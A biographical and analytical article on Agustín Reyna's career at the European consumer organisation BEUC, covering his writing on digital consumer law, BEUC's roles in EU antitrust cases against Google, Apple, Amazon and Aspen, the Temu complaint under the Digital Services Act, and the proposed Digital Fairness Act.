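# Agustín Reyna: the career of a consumer lawyer who became Director-General of BEUC

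## Legal training and first years at BEUC, 2009 to 2017

Agustín Reyna is an Argentine-Belgian lawyer who has led BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, as Director-General since June 2024. BEUC is an umbrella group in Brussels that represents consumers' interests to the EU institutions. According to BEUC's 2026 biography of Reyna, the group has more than 40 independent member organisations in 32 European countries. Its staff write position papers on draft laws, brief members of the European Parliament, sit on expert groups and intervene in cases before regulators.

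BEUC is a non-profit association under Belgian law and is listed in the EU's register of lobbyists. Its Executive Board appoints the Director-General. The EU provides some of BEUC's funding. BEUC's 2016 position paper *Proposal for a Directive on Contracts for the Supply of Digital Content*, which lists Reyna as its contact, is marked "Co-funded by the European Union" on its cover.

### Consumer law and competition law

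Reyna worked mainly on consumer law until January 2018, when he took charge of BEUC's competition work. Consumer law governs how a business may treat the people who buy from it, and it applies when an airline hides a baggage fee until the last click. Competition law deals with cartels, abuse of market power and harmful mergers, so it applies when two airlines agree on what the fee should be. The passenger overpays in both cases, but the authorities have to prove quite different things.

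Reyna's early writing often deals with two EU directives. One, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) of 2005, bans misleading and aggressive conduct towards consumers in every sector. A trader typically breaks it by giving false information, omitting something material or putting undue pressure on the buyer, if this is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The EU's Court of Justice describes the average consumer as reasonably informed, observant and circumspect. If a practice is likely to influence only an identifiable vulnerable group, such as children, it is judged by its likely effect on the average member of that group. An annex lists practices that are always unfair, such as calling a product "free" when the consumer has to pay for it.

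The older Unfair Contract Terms Directive, from 1993, covers the standard terms that a trader writes in advance. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. Unfair terms do not bind the consumer. If the wording is plain, courts may not apply this test to the main subject matter of the contract or to whether the price is adequate, although some countries allow this.

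### From Córdoba to Brussels

Reyna comes from Córdoba, Argentina, and studied law at the National University of Córdoba. In 2009 he moved to Belgium for an advanced master's degree in information and communication technology law at the University of Namur. He also holds a doctorate in law from the University of Bremen in Germany.

Sources differ on whether Reyna started at BEUC in 2009 or 2010. BEUC (2018) gave 2009 in the notice of his move to competition work. BEUC (2024) gave 2010 in the press release on his appointment as Director-General, as did the 2026 biography. Armangau and Kroet wrote in *New head of consumer group has AI, telco regulations in sights* (Euronews, August 2024) that he had started as an intern 14 years earlier, which also points to 2010. The later date has more support, though all of these accounts probably come from BEUC or Reyna. An internship during the Namur academic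 year of 2009–10 might explain both dates.

By 2012 he was one of two contacts for BEUC's papers on consumer contracts. In 2015 he became team leader on digital rights, and his title in this period was Senior Legal Officer and Digital Team Leader. According to a profile from the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the team covered copyright, data protection, telecommunications and competition, so his work included competition well before 2018. In 2017 the Trans-Atlantic Consumer Dialogue, a network of more than 75 consumer organisations in the EU and the United States, elected him EU co-chair of its intellectual property committee.

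### The optional sales law

His first big file was the Commission's October 2011 proposal for a Common European Sales Law, a complete set of contract rules that a trader and a consumer could choose for a cross-border sale instead of national rules. The Commission wanted to let traders sell across the EU under one set of rules, and it considered the proposal's level of consumer protection very high.

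BEUC opposed the whole design and published a preliminary position in March 2012. Its deputy director general, Ursula Pachl, presented the criticism at a workshop of the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, according to AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. BEUC's *Unfair Contract Terms in Business-to-Consumer contracts* (2012), which Pachl and Reyna prepared for that committee, is the fullest statement on contract terms.

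Pachl and Reyna's main objection was that the choice to use the optional European rules would in practice belong to the trader, because consumers do not negotiate the governing law of an online purchase. The trader would choose whichever law suited it. A term that was unfair under the buyer's national law could then become fair because the seller had picked the European rules. Pachl and Reyna also saw a clash with the Rome I Regulation, the EU law that determines which country's rules apply to a contract. In many cross-border sales, Rome I lets consumers keep the mandatory protection of their home country. Under the proposal, consumers would have lost that protection once they clicked to agree.

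The rest of the note compares the proposal with national law, term by term. Eight countries, including Austria, Spain and Sweden, allowed courts to review the price or main subject matter of a contract, but the proposal did not. French law treated eight kinds of clause as always unfair, while the proposal only presumed them to be unfair, so a trader could still defend them. German and Finnish courts could annul a whole contract if that was better for the consumer. The Commission had also exempted clearly worded terms on price and subject matter, and BEUC replied that "transparency and fairness of the contractual conditions are two different things".

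A weakness of this method is that comparing one European text with the strictest rule in each of 27 countries will always show losses. BEUC conceded that its results varied widely from country to country, and buyers might have gained where national law was weak. BEUC answered that stronger protection elsewhere in the text could not make up for weaker control of unfair terms, which it called the consumer's safety net. The argument about who chooses is stronger, because it holds whatever the level of protection.

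The problem was clearest with digital products. A study for the Commission had put consumers' losses from problems with digital content at €63 billion a year. The proposal contained modern rules for such products, but sellers could decline to use them. Reyna returned to this in a 2014 article in the law journal *Revue européenne de droit de la consommation*, on the place of consumer protection in the single market for digital content and the Commission's policy of optional regulation. In December 2015 the Commission proposed a binding directive on digital content to replace the sales law. BEUC had asked for binding legislation of this kind in 2012.

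### Who owns an e-book?

Copyright was the harder part of the digital policy work. Helberger, Loos and colleagues (2012) had pointed out that there were no general benchmarks for what buyers had a right to expect from digital content, and that copyright law made the question more complicated.

Suppose a reader pays for an e-book by pressing a button marked "buy". The licence forbids copying the file to another device or reselling it. A copyright lawyer starts from the rights-holder's control over copies. EU law lets countries make an exception for private copying, but in many of them the exception is only a defence against a claim of infringement. It does not oblige anyone to supply a file that the buyer can copy, and the licence may forbid copying that the statute allows. The rights-holder's control over resale of a printed book ends when a shop sells it, under a rule called exhaustion.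 The Court of Justice held in the Tom Kabinet case in 2019 that this rule does not extend to downloaded e-books. On this view, both clauses are probably valid.

A consumer lawyer looks at the terms of the sale instead. The seller will argue that the limited licence is itself the product, and so exempt from the fairness test, while the buyer will argue that the product was a book and the rest was small print. If the court sides with the buyer, it has to decide whether the clauses create a significant imbalance. Pachl and Reyna cited with approval a proposal by University of Amsterdam researchers to presume a term unfair if it removes a copyright exception to the consumer's detriment. In a country with a private copying exception, that presumption would cover the ban on copying but not the ban on resale, since no exception covers the resale of e-books. A further question under the UCPD is whether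 the word "buy" misled a customer who would have decided differently had the limits been clear.

The digital content directive, which the EU adopted in 2019, added another test. Spindler, in *Digital Content Directive And Copyright-related Aspects*, measures restrictions of this kind against what a consumer may reasonably expect, the standard in Article 8. A seller can avoid that standard by pointing out the particular restriction and obtaining the buyer's separate and express consent. A clause that is valid under copyright law can still entitle the buyer to remedies such as a price reduction or a refund. These remedies apply only against the seller and don't give the buyer a right to sell the file on.

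*What Place for Fairness in Digital Content Contracts?* (2020), a 242-page book in a University of Bremen series, is about this conflict. It proposes judging a restriction by two benchmarks, the consumer's legitimate expectations and the justification for the restriction. Applied to the e-book, the ban on copying to one's own second device looks weak on both. The ban on resale is easier to justify, because a used file is as good as a new one and would compete with it directly. Reyna probably wrote the book, and it probably grew out of his dissertation, but the evidence is circumstantial. The title echoes that of his 2014 article, and the series belongs to the university where he took his doctorate.

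The dispute continued after these texts were published. In its *Submission to the Open Consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), COMMUNIA was still asking for EU rules on digital ownership and fair licensing, a decade after the Commission gave up on its sales law.

### The music "value gap"

In 2016 Reyna wrote a short opinion piece, *A tale of two industries*, for the journal Internet Policy Review, stating that the views were his own. Record companies were complaining that huge numbers of people listened to music on YouTube, yet its owner, Google, paid far less in royalties than subscription services like Spotify. They called this the "value gap" and wanted to narrow the "safe harbour", the rule that shields a hosting service from liability for what its users upload.

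Reyna thought they had chosen the wrong remedy. He pointed out that removing unlicensed songs earns musicians nothing, so better takedown procedures could not close a gap in revenue. He also wanted the law to stop treating a home video of a child dancing to a song the same way as an upload of a whole album. The album should still face takedown, but the video should be protected by a new exception for user-generated content, like the one Canada adopted in 2012. The rest, in his view, was a commercial dispute over advertising money, and a copyright rule aimed at YouTube would bind every other site as well. He suggested using competition law instead, or issuing clearer guidance on the safe harbour.

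The warning about side effects is persuasive. The competition remedy is underdeveloped, since Reyna did not say what abuse a regulator would have to prove. EU legislators took the opposite approach in Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive, which makes large upload platforms liable for unlicensed works unless they meet a set of conditions. But the article also protects quotation, parody and pastiche, which gives users some of what Reyna wanted for them.

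### Paying with data

*The Perfect Match?* (Helberger, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Reyna, 2017), an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, is the most substantial of the early writings. It deals with services that cost no money but collect personal data. Lawyers had mostly left these to data protection law, which governs whether and how a company may process such data. The three, again writing in a personal capacity, argued that consumer law should apply alongside data protection law.

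Remedies are one reason. If a smart TV records what its owner watches and the seller never mentioned it, the recording may be unlawful under data protection law, but that does not settle whether the owner can return the TV. Depending on the country, consumer and contract law can let the owner end the contract or claim damages. The UCPD adds flexibility because the information a trader must give depends on what would change the buyer's mind. If a customer chose a smart watch on the understanding that the maker would not share the data, not disclosing the sharing could be an unfair practice as well as a data protection breach.

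In their torch app example, the app is free but copies the user's contact list and location, neither of which it needs to switch on a light. If the data count as the price, the exemption in the 1993 directive may stop a court from asking whether this is an unfair term. Otherwise, the court can examine the conditions under which the user had to hand over the data. Treating data as money could therefore leave consumers with less protection.

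Helberger and colleagues showed that some judges already reasoned this way. In 2013 a Berlin court struck down eight clauses in Apple's privacy terms for iTunes. In 2014, in a case over Facebook's "Find Friends" tool, the city's court of appeal treated a user's consent to data processing as a consumer decision that the UCPD protects. Germany's Federal Supreme Court later upheld the finding against Facebook. The rulings are all German, however, and depend partly on national rules about who may sue. The article's Norwegian examples, against the dating app Tinder and the running app Runkeeper, were complaints by a consumer body, not judgments.

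They were less sure about profiling. A company that knows when a person is tired or insecure can time its advertising to those moments, when a customer who is usually "average" may not be. They suggested that the law might need to recognise new groups of vulnerable consumers, perhaps including heavy internet users and people who track their own health, and called for more research.

They also saw that consumer law and data protection law could conflict. The Commission's draft directive on digital content treated personal data as a "counter-performance", something the consumer gives in return for a service. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, however, consent must be freely given, and the consumer may withdraw it at any time. It is hard to say what happens to a contract when one side can take back its payment at will. They wanted data protection to prevail in such conflicts,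 and warned that fundamental rights "should not be downgraded to mere individual consumer interests". They would have preferred to extend consumer law to services financed indirectly, such as through advertising, without calling data a payment. They also objected to the draft's condition that the consumer "actively" provide the data, since people whom a website tracks without their knowledge need protection more. The EU's data protection supervisor had raised similar objections, and the 2019 directive contains neither the condition nor the word "counter-performance".

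## Competition cases and the legal and economic department, 2018 to 2024

On 15 January 2018 Reyna became BEUC's Chief Competition Advisor. In explaining the move, BEUC said its members' daily contact with consumers could help authorities see where markets were failing. BEUC was already a complainant in the case over Google's search results, and an interested third party in three other EU investigations, into Android, cross-border pay-TV and the drug maker Aspen.

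### Harm when the price is zero

The appointment accompanied a research project on "consumer welfare" that BEUC had launched in November 2017 under the auspices of the Open Society Foundations, a grant-making network. Consumer welfare is a standard that competition authorities use to judge whether conduct is harmful. BEUC (2018) objected that it mainly measures price. If a free social network loses its last serious rival and then starts collecting twice as much data on its users, the price is still zero, so a test based on price shows no harm.

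The academic adviser was Ariel Ezrachi, professor of competition law at Oxford. His discussion paper *The Goals of EU Competition Law and the Digital Economy* (2018) was the first publication and gave Reyna as its contact. Ezrachi found several goals in the EU treaties and case law, including, as Oxford Law Blogs listed them, consumer well-being, the efficient allocation of resources and the structure of the market. If the law also protects the structure of the market, an authority does not have to show that anyone has paid more before it acts against a company that shuts out rivals.

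The project ended in October 2019 with a report by BEUC (2019), in which the project team, Ezrachi and Reyna, made 15 proposals. They said authorities should treat a fall in quality as harm, and could count unlawful data collection by a dominant company as such a fall. In some mergers, the companies might have to prove that the deal would not distort competition, since they know more about their plans than the authority does. For new legal theories, Ezrachi and Reyna advised authorities to consider accepting binding promises or waiving the fine.

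Ezrachi and Reyna also proposed that competition authorities consider borrowing the idea of the vulnerable consumer from consumer law. This proposal continues Reyna's earlier work on profiling. They cited a talk Reyna gave in Oxford in June 2019 about companies exploiting consumers' behaviour.

Ezrachi and Reyna told authorities to weigh effects that are hard to quantify and called for new metrics, but did not supply any. A court can check whether a price rose by 10%, but would struggle to measure how much a search engine's quality had declined.

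### Three ways into an antitrust case

EU law allows a company to be dominant but forbids it to abuse that position. To prove abuse, the European Commission defines a market and shows that the company dominates it and that its conduct is abusive. The Commission sends the company the charges in a "statement of objections" and hears its defence. It can then find an infringement, usually with a fine, or close the case without such a finding by making the company's own promises, called commitments, legally binding.

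A complainant asks the Commission to act and must show a legitimate interest. If the Commission issues charges, the complainant receives a copy with business secrets removed, may comment in writing and can ask to speak at the hearing. If the Commission wants to drop the complaint, it must give reasons, and the complainant can challenge a formal rejection in court.

An interested third party joins an investigation without having lodged a complaint. When the Commission admitted BEUC to the Aspen case, BEUC (2017) said this status gave it access to documents and the chance to give its views at hearings. The access is limited because, although the Commission must tell third parties what the case is about, only the accused company has a right to see the case file.

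An intervener comes in later, when the company challenges the decision before the EU's General Court. It must show an interest in the result, and it can only support one side's request, not add claims of its own. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a non-profit, intervened in a dispute between Apple and the Commission. FSFE's *DMA litigation* (2025) describes its written submission and the lawyer who would represent it at the hearing. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice only on points of law. A consumer group does not win compensation for consumers in any of these roles, and the fines go to the EU budget.

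### Google's shopping results

BEUC was first a complainant and then an intervener in the case over Google's comparison shopping service, which gathers offers from online shops. Rival services depended on Google's search engine for visitors. In June 2017 the Commission found that Google had favoured its own service on its results pages in 13 countries. SCL's *Google fined 2.4bn euros for preferring its own comparison shopping service* (2024) reports that Google placed its own results in a primary position. Google also pushed competing services down the ranking. Someone searching for a washing machine would see Google's offers immediately and might never reach a rival's.

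The fine was €2.42 billion, according to IRPA's *The Google Shopping case and the favourable treatment by a dominant undertaking*. Google challenged the decision, and BEUC intervened on the Commission's side. The General Court essentially upheld the decision in November 2021. BEUC also took part in the appeal, including the hearing in September 2023. The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed Google's appeal on 10 September 2024, according to its *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024). The dismissal ended the case.

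BEUC focused on the harm to buyers. In *Consumers welcome EU Court of Justice landmark ruling on Google Shopping* (2024), Reyna, by then Director-General, said Google had made rival services "virtually invisible" and so kept people from "potentially cheaper prices". The word "potentially" is fair because, although hiding a rival reduces the number of offers people compare, BEUC did not estimate how much they overpaid.

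The judges also held, according to Mondaq, that a company that favours its own service does not, "as a general rule", depart from fair competition. Google lost because its particular conduct was discriminatory, so the Commission would have to prove a new case against any other company.

BEUC's *EU top Court confirms Google illegally denied consumers choice* lists the judgment as a success because Google can no longer hide rival shopping services. That was too optimistic about Google Search as a whole, since in July 2026 the Commission again found that Google was favouring its own services there, this time under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), as BEUC reported in *European Commission is right to prevent Google's anti-steering and self-preferencing practices* (2026).

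### Android, Amazon, Apple and Aspen

Phone makers that wanted Google's app store had to pre-install Google Search and the Chrome browser, and could not sell devices running versions of Android that Google had not approved. BEUC joined the European Commission's investigation as an interested third party and later intervened before the General Court and the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to BEUC (2026), it argued that people tend to stay with whatever is already on the phone. The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in July 2018. In 2022 the General Court annulled a part of the decision about revenue-sharing deals and cut the fine to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice dismissed the final appeal on 2 July 2026 and accepted the finding of a "status quo bias" towards pre-installed apps (*Google Android*, 2026). BEUC was one of several interveners, so its influence on that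 finding is hard to isolate.

The Commission's Amazon case ended in December 2022 with binding commitments and no fine. The Commission had suspected Amazon of using independent sellers' private data to help its own retail business, and of bias in choosing which offer appeared in the "Buy Box", the panel with the purchase button. Amazon agreed to stop using the data in this way and to show a second offer. BEUC commented on Amazon's proposals in 2022. According to BEUC's *Commission antitrust decision obliges Amazon to give consumers more choice* (2022), the final text met its concerns, including on the design of the box.

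Apple barred music apps from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions outside the app. The streaming company Spotify complained to the Commission, and in June 2021 BEUC announced that it had been admitted to the case as an interested third party (Foo, 2021). Apple claimed that users could easily find the cheaper prices elsewhere. BEUC disputed this, and the Commission noted BEUC's contribution in the decision, according to BEUC's *European Commission requires Apple to lift music streaming restrictions*. In March 2024 the Commission ordered Apple to lift the restrictions and fined it over €1.8 billion. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that the Commission had raised the fine from about €40 million to deter Apple and companies of similar size.

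Apple told Fortune (2024) that the Commission had found no credible evidence of consumer harm in a market that was "thriving, competitive, and growing fast". But subscribers in a growing market can still pay more because they can't compare prices. In May 2024 Apple asked the General Court to annul the decision or at least reduce the fine, on grounds set out in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-260/24* (2024). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

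The Aspen case brought the clearest gain for patients. Aspen had raised the prices of several off-patent cancer drugs, in some cases by up to 1,500%. BEUC's Italian member Altroconsumo complained to the national authority, which fined Aspen €5 million in 2016. The Commission opened its own case in May 2017 and admitted BEUC to the proceedings that November. BEUC (2021) reported that in February 2021 the Commission made Aspen's promise to cut prices by an average of 73% for ten years legally binding. This case also ended without an EU fine.

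### How much of this was Reyna's work?

In its 2024 press release, BEUC credited Reyna with developing the competition practice that "led to" its interventions in all five cases. The dates support only part of that claim, because BEUC had complained about Google Search, joined the Android investigation and entered the Aspen case before January 2018. Reyna may have worked on the two Google cases earlier, since his digital team already covered competition. There is no similar link between his earlier work and the Aspen case, about which BEUC had written to the EU's competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, in October 2016, according to BEUC (2020).

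Reyna was in charge when BEUC commented on Aspen's offer in 2020, entered the Apple case in 2021 and worked on Amazon's commitments in 2022, and when the final Google Shopping hearing took place in 2023. Others shared the work. The lawyer A. Fratini represented BEUC in the Android appeal, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026), and Monique Goyens, then Director-General, spoke publicly for BEUC on Aspen, Amazon and Apple. Reyna is therefore best described as having led and expanded an existing body of casework.

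### The legal and economic department

Reyna was Head of Legal and Economic Affairs by October 2019 and later held the title of Director, though the date of the change is unclear. *Agustin Reyna*, a profile from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), lists five teams in the department, covering competition, digital policy, financial services, consumer rights, and redress and enforcement. Reyna led the financial services team himself and coordinated the competition work before the Commission and the EU courts.

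Reyna managed the department that included the digital team, but most of the credit for BEUC's campaign on the AI Act belongs to Pachl, who led the political work on AI. As Deputy Director General, she had overseen advocacy on digital rights, consumer rights and enforcement since 2010, according to BEUC (2024). She also represented BEUC in the Commission's high-level group on artificial intelligence, according to Principles for Data Economy's *Ursula Pachl*. She left at the end of April 2024, a few weeks before the EU adopted the AI Act.

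Reyna's outside posts matched the two fields he led directly. Since 2018 he has been a non-governmental adviser for the Commission to the International Competition Network, where competition authorities compare their methods. He was also a member of the Commission's Financial Services User Group, which advises on how financial rules affect people who use banks, insurers and investment products. He joined the stakeholder group that advises the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's supervisor for securities markets, and ESMA's *Agustín Reyna* (2024) still listed him as a member in June of that year.

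### From single cases to advance rules

Reyna told Armangau and Kroet in 2024 that competition cases had contributed to the Digital Markets Act (DMA), partly because antitrust enforcement was "too slow and too case-specific". The DMA, which the EU adopted in 2022, sets rules of conduct for "gatekeepers", the largest online platforms. These rules have applied since March 2024. The Commission does not have to define a market or prove harmful effects in each case, and the gatekeeper has to show that it complies. Several of the duties closely follow the cases in which BEUC took part.

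| Case | From complaint or opening to decision | Related DMA duty |
|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping | About six and a half years | Rank rival services on fair terms |
| Android | Over five years | Let users change default apps and choose a search engine and browser |
| Amazon | About three and a half years | Do not use sellers' private data to compete with them |
| Apple | About five years | Let app developers tell users about cheaper offers |

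Including appeals, thirteen years passed between the first Android complaint and the final judgment. But an appeal does not normally suspend the Commission's decision, so the years before the decision matter more to consumers. During those years a market can "tip", meaning that users, data and advertisers gather around one company until rivals can no longer catch up. Ezrachi and Reyna warned in 2019 that a remedy may end an abuse but will rarely restore the market that existed before it. They suggested rules set in advance for companies in gatekeeping positions, with lighter treatment for small and medium-sized firms.

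The best argument against such rules is that they also cover useful conduct. For example, a search engine might respond to a restaurant search with its own map, with directions one click away. This favours the company's own service, but many users will like it. In an antitrust case, the company can argue that the map helps consumers, and the Commission has to show that it restricts competition. Under a general ban, the company may remove the map to be safe. The Google Shopping judgment supports this objection, because the judges declined to treat all self-preferencing as unfair.

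Ezrachi and Reyna accepted that too much enforcement can discourage investment, but argued that too little can also do harm and that authorities should not assume digital markets will correct themselves. This is convincing for the rule drawn from the Apple case, since it is hard to see what users gain from not hearing about a lower price. It is less convincing for self-preferencing, because consumers do not benefit from losing a useful map just because the market had tipped, and the benefit from stronger rivals may take years to arrive.

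Setting rules in advance has not brought quick compliance either. The Commission's DMA decision against Google's self-preferencing came more than two years after the rules took effect. That was much faster than in the Google Shopping case, but BEUC concluded in 2026 that gatekeepers still probably breach the DMA "far too often". After the Android judgment, Reyna called for "much faster action" against big technology companies. A week later, when Apple lost a challenge to its gatekeeper status in July 2026, he told TechCentral.ie that the DMA was having a "positive impact" on choice.

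## Director-General from June 2024: appointment, priorities and enforcement

### The appointment

On 25 March 2024 BEUC's Executive Board announced that Reyna would succeed Monique Goyens, who was retiring after almost 17 years as Director-General. Reyna took office on 15 June, and Goyens stayed until the end of October to help with the handover. BEUC, which used a recruitment agency for the search, called Reyna's profile "outstanding", citing knowledge of the European consumer movement, expertise in consumer policy, and advocacy and relationship skills.

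In the same announcement, Reyna gave greenwashing, payment scams, unsafe products sold online and poor access to affordable, healthy food as examples of problems that consumers face, without ranking them. He also promised to keep BEUC's dealings with the EU institutions constructive and based on evidence.

Pachl, the deputy, had already left in April after more than 26 years, so BEUC lost its two most senior people within about six months. Pachl had also led the coordinated enforcement work, according to BEUC, and Reyna was about to make that field a priority.

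### "Unfinished business"

In the August 2024 interview with Armangau and Kroet, Reyna said he would not change much in how BEUC was managed, but that the European elections had changed the politics around it. He said compromises would be harder to reach because the new Parliament leaned further to the right and was more diverse. That is a practical problem for BEUC, which can suggest amendments but needs a majority of MEPs to vote for them.

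Reyna described the priorities as "unfinished business". The EU had passed the DMA and the Digital Services Act (DSA) in the previous term, and he wanted the Commission to enforce them. He also wanted an update of consumer law, partly to cover AI products, and new powers for the Commission to enforce it.

The main change Reyna wanted to stop was "market consolidation" in telecoms, meaning mergers between operators. The former national monopolies were asking for it, and he said their aim was to raise prices by reducing competition. He credited the opening of telecom markets to competition with giving Europeans cheap internet and mobile services.

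The operators say that Europe has dozens of mobile companies where the United States has a handful, and that most are too small and earn too little to pay for fibre and 5G networks. They argue that larger companies could spread those costs over more customers. In his report on European competitiveness, published a month after the interview, Mario Draghi largely agreed. A merger may raise both investment and bills, so both claims can be true. Reyna's argument is stronger when the merging operators are in the same country, because their customers lose a rival offer. A merger between, say, a Portuguese and a Polish operator does not reduce choice in either country, but it also saves less, because each country still needs its own masts and cables.

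### Why BEUC wants a central enforcer

If a hotel booking site shows a false "only one room left" warning in 20 countries, the practice is probably illegal in all of them under the UCPD. The national authorities can work together through the Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) network to agree on a common position, negotiate with the company and accept its promises to change. If the talks fail, they have to use their own national procedures. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) explains that the Commission helps to coordinate this work but cannot enforce the rules itself.

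If the same site had abused a dominant position, the Commission could have investigated and fined it directly. It has similar powers over gatekeepers under the DMA and over the largest platforms under the DSA. Reyna told Armangau and Kroet that consumer law needed a comparable system.

The maximum fines also differ. In joint CPC cases, national law must allow fines of at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. If the booking site earns €10 billion worldwide and €1 billion in those 20 countries, a 4% ceiling would be €40 million, while the DSA's ceiling of 6% of worldwide turnover would be €600 million.

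The case for a central enforcer is strongest when a company uses one website design across the EU, since 20 authorities would otherwise examine the same design. It is much weaker for a local scam, where the national authority knows the language and hears the complaints first. The Commission also has to choose its cases, and other companies would still face only the national authorities. In May 2025, the business associations BusinessEurope and EuroCommerce joined BEUC in calling for new CPC rules to improve cross-border enforcement.

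### The Temu complaint

The case of Temu, a Chinese-owned online marketplace, shows the difference a central enforcer makes. BEUC complained about it to the Commission in May 2024, a month before Reyna took over, and Goyens spoke for BEUC in the press. BEUC's *Taming Temu* lists three suspected breaches of the DSA. Temu gave too little information to trace the traders on its site. It used "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, to get them to spend more or to make it hard to close an account. It also failed to explain how it recommended products.

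Seventeen national groups filed the same complaint with their own authorities. BEUC expected those authorities to pass it to the Irish regulator, because Temu's EU office is in Ireland, and worried that it would take years, as data protection cases had. But the DSA gives the Commission a leading role once a platform has 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Temu reported more than 75 million. The Commission designated it a "very large online platform" at the end of May 2024. From then on Temu also had to assess the risks its service created and take measures to reduce them.

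The Commission requested information from Temu in June and October 2024 and opened formal proceedings on 31 October. It issued preliminary findings in July 2025 and fined the company €200 million on 28 May 2026, two years after the complaint. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu's 2024 risk assessment relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence from its own site, and seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal goods. In test purchases, a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or had parts that could come off and choke a child. Temu had also not properly examined whether its recommendations and paid influencers helped such products to spread.

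Temu disagreed with the decision and called the fine "disproportionate" in a statement to the Financial Times, according to Shopifreaks' *European Commission fines Temu $232M under Digital Services Act* (2026). The fine is large for a defective risk assessment, but it is only about 0.4% of Temu's 2025 worldwide turnover, which was €53 billion according to FashionUnited's *EU imposes 200 million euro fine on online retailer Temu*. The maximum fine would have been around €3.2 billion. This was only the second fine under the DSA, after one of €120 million for the social network X, and critics accused the Commission of using its powers too little.

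Reyna called the fine "a strong signal" and asked the Commission to finish the rest of the investigation. BEUC's *Temu sanctioned for not checking the risks it poses to European consumers* lists addictive design, recommendations and trader transparency as concerns that were still open. It also cites tests in France, Denmark and Germany in which 53 of 81 toys, pieces of jewellery and electronic products contained dangerous substances or materials. Tests on a few product types cannot show how much of Temu's catalogue is unsafe, but they make it hard to believe that dangerous goods are rare there.

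In October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's plan to fix the breach. Its five measures include a risk analysis specific to the site and a check on sellers who use Temu's promotional tools to push illegal goods. Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

Three weeks later, on 17 November, the Commission issued new preliminary findings about how Temu deals with the risks, whereas the fine concerned how it had assessed them. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* criticises Temu's product checks, content moderation and penalties for traders. The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) reports that Temu asks sellers for test reports on very few products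 and often does not read the ones it gets. It also reports that Temu classes toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but does not prioritise them in physical checks, and that a trader whose store Temu closes can keep selling through another. Temu may now see the file and reply, and a final decision could bring a second fine and an order to end the breach.

BEUC's *Commission's findings on Temu is a first step* overstates the link when it calls the November findings "a direct result" of its 2024 complaint. Both the findings and the earlier fine rest on duties that did not yet apply to Temu when BEUC filed, and neither settles any of the three breaches BEUC listed, which concerned dark patterns, recommendations and traceability. Two and a half years later, BEUC was still waiting for an answer on all three. The complaint did come first and draw attention to unsafe products, and the Commission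 says that information from unnamed third parties helped with the fine.

The CPC network has also been investigating Temu for suspected breaches of consumer law. The Commission cannot impose a fine in that case, even if a manipulative design breaks both consumer and digital law. Reyna used the May decision to call for closer cooperation between the authorities that enforce the two. Central powers would not guarantee speed, though. The 2026 fine took two years, which was quick compared with the antitrust cases BEUC had worked on, but it did nothing for a shopper who had bought an unsafe charger in 2024.

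### The Digital Fairness Act

Reyna told Armangau and Kroet in 2024 that BEUC had studied online consumer protection and worked closely with the Commission before the Commission decided to review its consumer directives. He expected the review to lead either to amendments or to a new Digital Fairness Act (DFA). The review concluded later that year that the directives were still sound in principle but becoming less effective against newer practices such as dark patterns and influencer marketing.

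BEUC's case for new rules starts with the age of the UCPD, which dates from 2005. The DSA and the AI Act cover only particular online problems, so the UCPD remains the "safety net" for everything else. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, BEUC says this net "needed to be reworked" and cites a 2022 study for the Commission in which 97% of the most popular websites and apps had at least one dark pattern. That figure counts a mildly annoying pop-up the same as a hidden charge, so it is a poor measure of harm, but it does suggest that a general ban on unfair practices had not changed how companies design their sites.

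Goutbeek (2025), in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing law already covered these harms. BEUC argues in *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* that it does not cover them well enough. Both sides can cite the "only one room left" warning. The UCPD already bans the warning if it is false, so the problem in that case is enforcement. If it is true but the site repeats it on every page, a court has to decide whether it would sway the average consumer, and a specific rule would avoid years of argument.

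On 10 November 2026, the day before the Commission published its proposal, Reyna called the DFA "a much-needed tool to give consumers back control". He mentioned subscriptions that are hard to cancel, unclear ticket prices and "low stock" warnings, and said influencers should not quietly sell people anti-wrinkle cream. He asked the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, to support the proposal's aims. He did not assess its wording, on which BEUC planned to comment after publication.

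The proposal would repeal the UCPD and replace it with a regulation, a law that applies directly in every member state. EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) and EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describe the main additions:

| Practice | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Dark patterns | A ban for every trader with a website or app, plus a list of designs that are always unfair |
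| Addictive design | Users can switch off features that encourage compulsive spending |
| Virtual currencies | Prices also shown in real money; off by default for minors in products aimed at or used by them |
| Games | No gambling-like features for minors, such as paying to win |
| Influencers | Each promotion labelled "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration" |
| Event tickets | Buyers in an online queue see the current price and the highest possible price |
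| Subscriptions | Easier cancellation and an end to unwanted automatic renewals |

The choice of a regulation matters because the Commission can only enforce rules that apply directly. A parallel proposal to revise the CPC rules would let it investigate large cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Together the two proposals contain most of what Reyna asked for in August 2024. The Commission estimates that the package could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time.

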